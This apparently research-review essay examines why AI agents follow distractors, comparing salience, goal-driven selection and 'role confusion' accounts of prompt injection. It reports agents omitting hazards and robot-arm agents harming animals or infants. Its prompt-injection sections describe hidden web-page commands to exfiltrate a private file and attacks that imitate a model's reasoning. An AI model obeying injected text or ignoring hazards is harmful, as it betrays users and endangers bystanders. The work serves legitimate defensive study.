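Ma and colleagues tested whether the models followed distractors because they could not make out what else was clickable. They gave the models a written list of the available actions along with the screenshot, without marking which were correct. On the pop-ups, the share of distracted actions rose from 6.5% to 26.0% for GPT-4o, from 11.9% to 21.7% for Claude and from 22.4% to 72.4% for LLaVA-1.6.

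Part of this increase comes from a drop in invalid actions. LLaVA's fell from 76% to 12%, so it made many more valid clicks that could count as distracted. Among its gold and distracted actions, the distracted share fell from 93% to 83%. GPT-4o's share rose from 7% to 26% by the same measure, so the list did make it more distractible. In the search scenario, the list helped some models a great deal. GLM-4v's rate, for example, dropped from 36.4% to 3.2%.

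Knowing the options is therefore not enough to prevent distraction. The result also counts somewhat against the salience account, because a written list puts the bright button and the small "No thanks" in the same plain format, which should reduce the bright button's advantage, although the models could still see the screenshot.

### Later tests of agents

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-ups with no visual appearance. These were advertisements, surveys and notifications in the accessibility tree, a text outline of what is on the screen. Each of 13 models was given an agent's situation frozen just before a decision, and another model judged its next action. Eleven models acted on the pop-ups in about 2% of cases or fewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15%.

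Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text format explains why their models did so much better than the screenshot agents in earlier work. This would support the salience account, since a pop-up in an accessibility tree has no colour or size. But pop-ups can also distract a model that sees no pixels. When Ma and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model, written descriptions of their pop-up screens, it followed the pop-up 54% of the time. The larger Llama 3.1 70B never did so in *MIRAGE-Bench*, but the two tests differ in wording and scoring as well as model size, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

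*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with a broader range of disturbances in tool-use and search tasks, while keeping the tasks solvable. "User noise" included contradictory, vague or rambling requests, and "tool noise" included failed calls, wrong results and redundant output. Scores fell by 20.8% on average. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with user noise and to 0.61 with tool noise.

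Much of this drop has nothing to do with distraction. Failed tool calls caused the largest share, and an agent whose tool fails lacks information it needs. Redundant information, which is closer to a distractor in the sense used here, had a relatively mild effect.

Other benchmarks test agents on dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into actions they did not intend. *SusBench* (2025) inserts nine types into live websites and can test people on the same pages as agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested six agents on 16 types. Some dark patterns work by being conspicuous, such as a pop-up that keeps coming back, while others work by being easy to miss, such as an extra charge added to a basket. An agent's overall susceptibility to dark patterns is therefore a poor measure of how easily salience captures it.

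*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested five shopping agents and found that pop-ups disrupted them more than banners did. GPT-4o often clicked on misleading elements, while the newer GPT-5.1 largely resisted both pop-ups and banners. But GPT-5.1 was still easy to deceive with inconspicuous changes. It consistently failed to detect when a shop redirected it to another domain, and it went ahead to checkout when the price had changed abnormally.

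### Visual search in vision-language models

Visual salience can capture a model only if the model registers it, and models may not. Attention modules in vision transformers often give more weight to ordinary items than to the odd one out. Several studies have therefore tested vision-language models on the search tasks that psychologists use with people.

People find a red item among blue ones about equally fast whether the set size, the number of items in the display, is five or fifty. Psychologists call this pop-out. When the target is a conjunction of features, such as a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares, each additional item slows people down.

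Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked three models which quarter of a picture contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o located a digit in an odd colour 85% of the time, and its accuracy did not fall as the number of other digits rose to 99. It located a circle that was clearly larger than the rest 83% of the time, however many circles there were. When the circle was only slightly larger, its accuracy was 43% and fell as circles were added. Ninety people who saw the pictures briefly showed a similar pattern. Odd colours were also the easiest targets for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its accuracy declined slightly as items were added. Llama 3.2 90B did poorly on most of the tasks.

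*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with three lightweight Google models on displays of 4 to 256 items. The task was to say whether a solid yellow square, or a cube in the three-dimensional version, was present. When the target had a unique colour, the models made errors on fewer than 5% of trials at every set size. In the harder conjunction searches, their error rates reached 40–50%, about as bad as guessing. Conditions that were hard for people were generally hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates.

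People and the models differed in how they used goals. Adding blue circles to a display of yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people and harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues think people ignored everything blue and then checked the shapes of the few yellow items. The models, which answered in a single pass, apparently could not narrow the search this way.

Accuracy alone can hide how much effort a search takes. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning as a substitute for reaction time. With a red T among black Ts, token counts stayed nearly flat as the number of items grew from 4 to 32. With a red T among red Ls and black Ts, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each additional item when the target was present. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were still right 98% of the time with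 32 items, whereas GPT-4o's accuracy had fallen to 50%.

Search can also be asymmetric. People find a tilted bar among vertical ones more easily than a vertical bar among tilted ones. The models Wick tested had the most trouble confirming that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one. GPT-5.5 always answered correctly but typically used 241 reasoning tokens in that arrangement, against 69 in the reverse. Claude Opus 4.8, which hardly reasoned, was right on only 51 of 100 such displays, against 96 of 100 in the reverse arrangement. The question mentioned a "tilted" bar in one arrangement and a "vertical" bar in the other, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

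GPT-4o shares at least one asymmetry with people. In pictures of shaded spheres, it located a sphere lit from below 73% of the time and one lit from above 55%, and Burden and colleagues found the same asymmetry in people.

Contrast in colour and size clearly affects what these models can find. But in all these experiments, the item that stood out was also the target. A test of capture needs an irrelevant item that stands out, like the red square in Theeuwes's additional-singleton task. Pop-out is necessary for capture by visual salience, but a model can show pop-out without capture.

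### Plausible distractors

Many distractors in tests of agents are also plausible next steps. Ma and colleagues required this when they instructed GPT-4 to write distractions. In their example, someone who wants to watch videos of a computer game might fall for an advertisement for gaming companions, but would not be distracted by one for lipstick. The resulting pop-ups were both conspicuous and related to the user's goal, so one cannot tell from the distraction rates which property was responsible.

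A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that wording matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues changed what the pop-ups said but kept a simple layout, with one button to accept and one to reject. When the accept button was rewritten so that it seemed to serve the user's goal as well, GPT-4o's distracted actions rose from 5% to 39%. When the reject button was rewritten in emotional language, in the style of "Cruelly Leave", distracted actions rose to 33%. The exact figures mean little, because the rewritten pop-ups covered only eight goals and their advertisements were also tailored to those goals.

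*No More, No Less* (2026) varied relevance more systematically, with agents that work through a text terminal. Some distractors were generic, others matched the files the agent was working with, and others closely matched the task itself. The model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the generic distractors, 68% of those that matched the files and 50% of those that matched the task. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. If conspicuousness were the main cause of distraction, the generic distractors should have been at least as effective as the others.

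The best evidence that appearance matters on its own comes from *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, which changed the styling of one item in a list without changing its text or function. The pages came from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, and each agent saw each version 50 times. On average, coloured backgrounds raised the item's click rate by 11.7 percentage points. For OpenAI's computer-use agent, an orange background raised it from 36% to 50%.

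The effect was sometimes much larger. A green background raised the share from 28% to 77% for GLM-4.1V, even though the model's written reasoning mentioned the item no more often than before, but one shade of purple lowered the share to 6%. Contrast alone doesn't explain why two strong colours had opposite effects. The model may have learned to associate particular colours with particular kinds of buttons or notices, which would be an effect of selection history.

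Every item in the list was an acceptable choice in this experiment, so an agent that picked a hotel because its listing had an orange background still found the user a hotel. Salience can evidently affect which option an agent picks when several serve the goal about equally well, but this is a weaker effect than making the agent drop the goal.

### A test that separates the two

A better test would vary a distractor's conspicuousness and its content one at a time. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses a similar design to study a different question, pairing each misleading chart with a clean one and keeping the workflow, available actions and scoring the same.

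In the booking example, the airline's page could show a pop-up in either muted or bright colours. It could offer either lipstick or an upgrade on flights to Oslo. Together with a page that has no pop-up, this makes five versions:

| | Muted colours | Bright colours |
|---|---|---|
| **Lipstick** | Inconspicuous and unrelated | Conspicuous and unrelated |
| **Oslo upgrade** | Inconspicuous and related | Conspicuous and related |

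The salience account predicts that the bright lipstick offer will distract the agent more than the muted one, whereas the goal account predicts that the offer's subject will matter much more than its colour. If colour makes a difference only for the upgrade, salience may amplify a distractor that already matches the goal but not capture the agent by itself.

The pop-up should be the same size in all versions, because a larger one is easier to hit by accident and may cover the fare the agent needs. The muted version must still be legible. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, blurring an item's whole card, including the text, sharply reduced clicks, probably because the agents could no longer read it. Both offers should avoid commands, so the agent has no reason to mistake them for the traveller's instructions. The traveller's request should name a specific flight, so the agent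 isn't just looking for whatever stands out.

The experiment would also need many trials, because capable models rarely follow pop-ups. If the muted lipstick offer distracted an agent 5% of the time and the bright one 10%, the experiment would need about 435 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

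## The case that goals govern what trained agents notice

Capable models rarely follow generic pop-ups, but distractors that resemble the task mislead them much more often, as the goal account predicts. If training on instructions has taught these models to select what the current task needs, they should also make the opposite mistake, perhaps more often, and ignore things their users would want them to notice, such as the fraud warning during the flight booking.

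### Where models look when the task changes

In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a model picks out different things in the same picture when its task changes. The study used 4,887 everyday scenes with existing recordings of human eye movements. Ten people had searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had viewed it freely to prepare for a memory test.

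Zhang gave the same two tasks to Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B and asked for the coordinates of the places they would look. Neither model had been trained specifically on these eye movements. For each picture and task, Zhang collected 20 answers, kept up to five points from each and blurred them into a map, then made similar maps from the human fixations. A correlation of 1 between two maps means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

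This is a crossover design. If the task matters, the model's search map should match the searchers better than the free viewers, and its free-viewing map should match the free viewers better. A model that ignored the task would produce the same map both times, so its map would match the same group better under both tasks.

| Model and scenes | Search map: searchers | Search map: free viewers | Free map: free viewers | Free map: searchers |
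|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, target present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, target absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, target present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gemma, target absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The crossover appeared in every case. The 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because the model was prompted to point at the target if it was clearly visible, and people also look straight at a visible target. Scenes without the target are a better test, since the model has to work out where the object would probably be. Given a picture of a buffet with no bottle in it, Qwen wrote a suggestion to look behind a stack of plates, because bottles often stand near a serving area. When the task was to remember the same picture, it wrote about a pie that was "very eye-catching".

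For comparison, Zhang cites earlier results from DeepGaze II, a salience model trained on human fixations. Its correlation with free viewers was 0.46, about the same as Qwen's, but its correlation with people searching for a visible target was only 0.24. Salience is a poor predictor of where people look when they are searching for something.

Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights. These maps generally matched human fixations less well, but the crossover remained. In scenes without the target, Qwen's search maps correlated at 0.21 with searchers' fixations and 0.15 with free viewers'. Zhang had picked the layers that best matched human fixations on 54 pilot images, so a typical layer might do worse.

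The study supports the claim that goals guide selection, but it doesn't show that goals override salience. Zhang never tested a target against a conspicuous distractor, and the picture set excludes scenes with people or animals, which often attract attention. The models also only pointed at places, and a model that can locate a "No thanks" button can still press the orange one.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, come closer to testing salience against goals. They translated the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B into rankings of words, assuming that a high-ranking word names something the model has available at that point. One picture showed a dog in the foreground and a cat far away beside a tree. When the model was asked a neutral question, "dog" ranked above "cat" in the relevant layers. When it was asked about the distant part of the scene, "cat" and "tree" moved up,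 and it answered "cat". In another picture, telling the model to ignore a book lowered the rank of "book", although the model answered "cup" with or without that instruction.

These are single illustrations, but they suggest that prominence matters most when the question leaves the choice open. The web agents affected by coloured backgrounds also had an open choice, since any item in the list would have served the user.

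### What a narrow task leaves out

In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a film and counted the passes between basketball players in white shirts. About half of the viewers did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it affects experts too. In a later study, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules missed a matchbook-sized gorilla that the experimenters had added, although many had looked directly at it.

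Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for something similar in AI models. Let *R* be 1 if a model reports a hazard and 0 if it does not. The inattentional gap for one item is

*IG* = *R*(open) − *R*(task)

where "open" means that the model was asked to report everything important, and "task" that it was given a narrower job. Shin averages the gap only over items with *R*(open) = 1, so a hazard that the model cannot detect does not count. Suppose a model reports 60 of 64 hazards when asked openly, and only 15 of those 60 when given the narrow task. Its gap is 45/60, or 0.75.

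Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can quickly be fatal. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned the dangerous finding.

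The figures for the work-up may be somewhat too low, because the judging models read only the first 1,500 characters of each response and could have missed a warning near the end. When Shin reran the scenarios with judges that read whole responses, the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19–20% of cases. The gap is still very large, and the models completed the nodule work-up about nine times out of ten.

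The gap was smaller in 36 driving scenarios. When asked only about the vehicle ahead, the models still mentioned a hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58–97% of cases. Shin attributes the smaller gap to the greater salience of the driving hazards, but the two sets also differ in subject and in how much work the request involved.

The image study is closer to the gorilla experiment. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest X-rays and asked the models either to count the ribs or to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. GPT-4o mentioned the star in 96% of cases when describing the image and never when counting ribs. Sonnet's rate fell from 88% to 54% and Haiku's from 79% to 50%. A yellow star on an X-ray is highly salient, so these omissions count against the idea that models will mention whatever stands out.

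The open request implied that there might be something to find, and GPT-4o reported artificial objects in 36% of images that had none. The set also had only 12 images, of which two were duplicates, one was an anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of X-ray equipment. Removing these did not change the pattern.

Part of the gap may come from short answers. In another experiment, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku mentioned it 88% of the time, although the OpenAI models still left it out.

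### Exceptions and second opinions

Shin also tested three stronger models on 24 of the radiology scenarios. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, although many of its responses were empty, which left only nine pairs for the work-up comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83–96%. Claude still reported 96% of the findings when the instruction forbade mentioning any other finding or safety warning and said that doing so would count as failure.

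A narrow task therefore does not have to suppress warnings. Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers when training models. This would explain why the gap depended more on the developer than on the size of the model, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

A second model can also flag what the first one leaves out. Shin gave Sonnet 4.6 GPT-4o mini's nodule reports, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag any missing critical finding. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the 24 dangerous findings, and Sonnet flagged them all. In 24 scenarios without a dangerous finding, Sonnet raised three false alerts, none of which reported a nonexistent emergency. Two were about missing negative or stability statements, and one was a disagreement with how the report had classified the nodule.

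Sonnet succeeded here because its task was to find omissions. This is the expected result if goals govern what agents notice, since the dangerous finding is irrelevant to a nodule work-up but is what a checker is looking for.

### Blindness or obedience?

Shin answers the objection that the models were not blind to anything and simply described the nodule they were asked about. People in the gorilla experiment were also following an instruction, Shin argues, and that instruction caused them to miss the gorilla. The same happens in medicine. When 12 ophthalmologists were asked to rule out melanoma, 11 missed signs of iron toxicity.

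The objection seems right for the strictest instruction. A model told to mention only the nodule has good reason to leave out everything else, so its omissions are weak evidence about what it noticed. But the request for a detailed work-up forbids nothing. A doctor who asked for one would certainly want to hear about a collapsed lung, so leaving it out is an error even if the model was trying to follow the request.

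Shin's reply is less convincing as evidence that the models failed to notice. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) says that viewers were stunned when someone asked after the film whether they had seen the gorilla, so they had not simply left it out of their answers. Shin never asked the models a follow-up question in the same conversation. Even that would not settle the matter, because a model can consult the image again, whereas the viewers could no longer see the film. Reading the model's internal states while it counts ribs, as Huang and Wang did for other pictures, would be more informative.

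Obedience also poorly explains why agents ignore information that would help with the task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the agents' working environments. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores, the agents could read documentation of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of attempts and used the command in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across a solution file in 79–81% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37–50%.

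Giving the agents a file-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues think agents with a dedicated tool fall back on learned routines and examine their surroundings less. The agents may instead have left the solutions alone because using them looked like cheating, but it is hard to see why a new tool would make a model more scrupulous.

In *MixRea*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of the problem in 21 older models. Each multiple-choice question stated one premise outright and left another, equally necessary one in the background story. The models disregarded the background clue in 9–20% of cases. Cai and colleagues did not ask about the clue on its own, so in some of these cases the models may have noticed it but failed at the reasoning.

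### Current models with a robot arm

Most of the models in Shin's study are now old. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested newer ones as controllers of a simulated robot arm in household scenes. In one scene, the agent is told to close a microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. None of the 91 hazardous scenes offered a safe way to follow the instruction, so the agent should have refused in all of them.

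Chang and colleagues also showed each model the same scenes and instructions without putting it in control, and asked whether following each instruction would be a safety risk. The table covers five of the 12 models. In the remaining episodes, the agent neither refused on safety grounds nor caused harm, usually because it failed at the task.

| Model | Called it risky when asked | Refused during the task | Caused harm |
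|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

The gap remains, though it is much smaller in the strongest models. The first column probably overstates what the models recognise, because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Such over-reporting is a real possibility. In *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of the 11 older models tested reported a hazard more than half the time when asked about simulated kitchen scenes with no added hazard.

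To find out why the agents caused harm, Chang and colleagues sorted 1,224 harmful episodes by the short thoughts the agents wrote after choosing their actions. In 48.7%, the agent never mentioned the victim, or never treated the source of danger as dangerous. In 16.3%, it saw a danger and went ahead anyway. In most of the rest, it mentioned the relevant objects without seeing a danger. When no living thing was at risk, the share with no mention rose to 70%. Because the thoughts were short and written after the decision, the agent may have noticed a hazard without mentioning it.

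Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, failed to mention the hazard in only 16.9% of its harmful episodes and knowingly went ahead in 67.6%. For example, it put medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby. It had noticed that the baby mattered but guarded against the wrong danger, which is more a failure of judgement than of selection.

Agents caused harm in 25.2% of episodes when the original instruction described the hazard, compared with 49.7% when only the image revealed it. This fits the goal account, since the instruction defines the task, although the hazards described in words were also more blatant. Adding a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

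Torres-Fonseca and colleagues required agents to fix any hazard in a kitchen before continuing with a chore. Even with a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the right corrective action only 60% of the time, although it could identify 92% of the hazards when asked. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 20% and 57%.

Giving the Qwen agent the findings of a separate safety judge raised its score from 20% to 32%, a much smaller improvement than Shin's checker achieved. Shin counted a hazard as reported as soon as the checker mentioned it, whereas here the agent still had to act on the warning. The judge's findings raised the agent's score on misused appliances from 1% to 71% but lowered its score on fire hazards from 71% to 44%.

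### The trade-off between capture and omission

Measuring errors in an agent's selection requires two rates. The capture rate is the share of irrelevant items that the agent follows, and the omission rate is the share of important but unrequested items that it ignores. *EMBGuard* (2026), a study of safeguards for robots, describes a tension between these errors, in which agents that concentrate on the task miss risks and agents that put safety first see risks everywhere.

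Suppose the booking agent scores every item outside its task from 0 to 1 by how much it seems to matter, and responds only to items that score above a threshold. Genuine warnings usually score higher than distractors, but their scores overlap, and the agent meets 20 distractors for every genuine warning. The last two columns give the total penalty per genuine warning, counting each followed distractor as 1 and each missed warning as 30 in one column and 100 in the other. All the numbers are invented.

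| Threshold | Capture rate | Omission rate | Cost if a miss counts 30 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 5% | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 15% | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 35% | 12.5 | 37.0 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 65% | 19.9 | 65.4 |

At a threshold of 0.4, for example, the agent follows 5 of the 20 distractors and misses 15% of warnings. If missing a warning is as bad as following 30 distractors, the total penalty is 5 + 0.15 × 30 = 9.5. Raising the threshold always lowers the capture rate and raises the omission rate. The best threshold is 0.4 with a penalty of 30 for a missed warning, and 0.2 with a penalty of 100.

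The strictest setting would do best on a test with only distractors, although it misses two thirds of the warnings, and the loosest would do best on a test with only hazards. A lower capture rate is therefore an improvement only if the omission rate hasn't risen as a result.

A separate checker lets the main agent keep a strict filter, but the checker also raises false alarms. Shin's checker did so in about 12% of cases without a dangerous finding. If 10 out of 1,000 reports left out something critical, a checker like this might catch all 10 but also raise about 124 false alerts. Doctors who had to read every alert might soon stop paying attention.

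An agent can lower both error rates at once only by getting better at telling warnings from distractors. For the booking agent, this largely means judging where a message came from.

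## The case that prompt injection is a mistake about who is speaking

The remark about Friday on the airline's page would do no harm if the booking agent treated it as a note from a stranger, since only the traveller can change the travel date. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) makes the most developed case that prompt injection is a mistake about who is speaking. It argues that a model obeys injected text because the text sounds like a source the model trusts.

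### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

A language model receives its input as one long string of tokens, which includes the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and any pages it has fetched. The software around the model divides the string with role tags, which mark the source of each stretch of text. Ye and colleagues distinguish five roles. System text contains general rules, user text contains requests, reasoning is the model's private working, assistant text is the model's replies to the user, and tool text is outside material such as a web page. Users and websites normally cannot write real tags, because the software alters anything that looks like one.

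Roles also carry different amounts of authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed that models should defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. It compares a model without such a ranking to a computer that gives every program full access. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe an order of trust that puts the system first, followed by the developer, the user and then tools. A booking agent that follows this order would use the timetable on an airline's page but ignore any instruction there to change the date.

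The agent could resist that instruction by recognising that the text comes from a tool, in which case the wording would not matter. It could also resist by noticing that the text resembles attacks from its training, but then a new wording might get through. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mainly on familiarity with attacks. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuned models often use shortcuts, inferring a text's role from the type of task or from how close the text is to the start of the input.

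### How role probes work

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal states. Ye and colleagues built theirs to show which role a model assigns to each token:

1. They took 250 passages of web text that did not come from conversations and put a copy of each passage inside each of the five kinds of role tag.
2. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the hidden state of every token, which is the list of numbers that represents it partway through the network. They left out the tags themselves.
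3. They trained a linear classifier to tell from a token's hidden state which kind of tag surrounded it.
4. They applied the classifier to real conversations, which it had never seen.

For a hidden state *h*, the classifier gives role *r* the probability

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ·*h* + *b*ₛ)

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each one. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's "Userness", and that of the tool role its "Toolness".

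The training text must be neutral because in real conversations, the text inside user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn either the tags or the style. The training copies avoid this problem because only their tags differ.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the reasoning of the model gpt-oss-20b an average probability of 85% for the reasoning role. The figure was 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. In the latter case, the probe assigned the same text only a 2% probability for the user role.

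They then moved the users' messages in 200 conversations into tool tags, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains a command written in a user's style.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

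If the tags determined the role, Toolness would be close to 100% in the last column. The tags have some effect, but style has a larger effect in all four models.

This does not show that the models lose track of the tags altogether. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes directly to separate instructions from data in a conventional Llama model. The probes did so reliably after the first several layers, even on prompts designed to rule out simple shortcuts in the wording. The two studies used different models and prompts, but a model may well contain information about the source that has too little influence on what the model does.

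### Does the perceived role cause obedience?

To connect the probe to behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it came in 212 versions, many of which attributed the command to a particular source, such as the user or a tool. Ye and colleagues measured the command's Userness before the agent responded. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

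Userness also predicted success among versions that named the same source. For versions that attributed the command to the assistant, the fitted relation between the probability of success *p* and the Userness *U* was

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.16 + 6.01 · *U*

Raising *U* from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore raises the predicted success rate from 17% to 70%.

Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning show a similar pattern. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests under standard attacks, but with about 60% when the attack imitated their reasoning. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Restating the same justifications in ordinary prose cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, so style mattered far more than the quality of the argument. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues say that leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, apparently because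 they have learned to treat their own reasoning as untrustworthy.

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction, but doubts that they show causation. What the probe measures could accompany successful attacks without causing them. To test this, Mogford steered the model by adding numbers to its hidden states while it ran. Steering that raised the probe's score for how much text resembled reasoning did not clearly change how often the attacks succeeded. But neither did steering along a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, so the test was probably too weak to detect a cause.

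Mogford also replaced the model's internal representation of the imitated reasoning with that of the plain version. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Two other findings count somewhat against the role account. About 95% of the internal difference between the imitated reasoning and the plain version lay outside the directions that the probe reads, and the probe no longer predicted success when Mogford compared only texts in the same style. All of these results come from tests on 16 harmful requests.

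Ye, commenting online as charlescye, agrees that the probe measures the perceived role and does not identify its cause inside the model. Ye's causal argument relies on the experiment with the fixed command. Any hidden factor behind the result would have to respond to real tags, respond to false claims about the source and make the model comply. Ye argues that such a factor would be the perceived role, or part of it.

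This argument assumes that the surrounding text affects obedience only through the perceived role. That text might also make the command stand out from the rest of the page, which would be an effect of salience. Later steering experiments on gpt-oss-20b support the role account more directly. Shifting the command's representation from the "tool" version towards the "user" version raised the success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%, and shifting it the other way reduced a high success rate to almost zero. So something close to the perceived role probably causes obedience, at least in this model.

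### What the salience and role accounts predict

Suppose the airline's page suggests a Friday departure, either in a bright banner written like an advertisement or in a line of small print that reads as if the traveller wrote it.

| Distractor | Salience account | Role account |
|---|---|---|
| Loud, in an advertiser's style | Often changes the booking | Seldom does, because an advertiser has no authority over the date |
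| Quiet, in the traveller's style | Seldom changes the booking | Often does, because the agent takes it for a request |

The evidence on the loud distractor is mixed. The effect of coloured backgrounds on web agents and GLM-4v's susceptibility to pop-ups fit the salience account. The role account does little to explain them, because neither a coloured background nor an ordinary advertisement poses as the user. But GPT-4o seldom followed the same pop-ups, as the role account would predict.

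Injections that are easier to recognise also seem to fail more often. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared ways of detecting injections from the internal states of two open models. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a Qwen model, PIShield, a detector trained to notice that an injection is present, scored 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. On a Gemma model, it scored 0.98 and 0.82.

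A role probe showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on successful attacks than on failed ones (0.82 versus 0.63 for Qwen, and 0.80 versus 0.76 for Gemma). This probe measured resemblance to system text, not user text, and successful attacks may have differed from failed ones in length or topic. A detector based on attention weights identified successful attacks better than the probe did.

The results for the quiet distractor favour the role account. Models followed the inconspicuous directives in Su and colleagues' documents, although some of these sounded more like an editor than like the user. In the hidden-command experiment, the agent often obeyed a few lines in a long web page. But Ye and colleagues did not measure how conspicuous those lines were, and a command to upload a file stands out in an encyclopedia article.

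Their comparison between named sources comes closest to separating the two accounts. Only 24% of the 212 versions attributed the command to the user, but all of the top 5% by Userness did. Falsely attributing a command to the user is probably about as conspicuous as falsely attributing it to a tool in the same format. A better test would keep the request the same and vary loudness and voice separately, as the proposed pop-up experiment does with colour and subject.

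### Could style be a learned form of salience?

A defender of the salience account can reply that sounding like a user is another way to attract attention. Training could make instruction-like text attract attention by itself, much as past rewards did for colours in Anderson and colleagues' experiment. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out, models learn to trust system and user text even from data not designed to teach this, because such text usually contains instructions that the model then follows.

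Zverev and colleagues report a result that fits this reply. They found a direction in a conventional model's hidden states that indicates "this is an instruction". It was wrongly active on 12% of the tokens in the data part of the input, and on 39% of the tokens in instructions inserted there. The model may be reacting to the form of a command without representing who wrote it.

Some cues also fit both accounts. Position, for example, can make a passage salient and also affects its perceived role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a real system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

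A learned pull towards instruction-like wording is an effect of selection history, not of salience in the sense of contrast with the surroundings. The disagreement is still more than verbal, because the two views predict different results when the wording stays the same and only its source changes. The pull should be equally strong wherever the words come from, whereas a mistake about who is speaking should disappear once the model has a reliable signal of the source.

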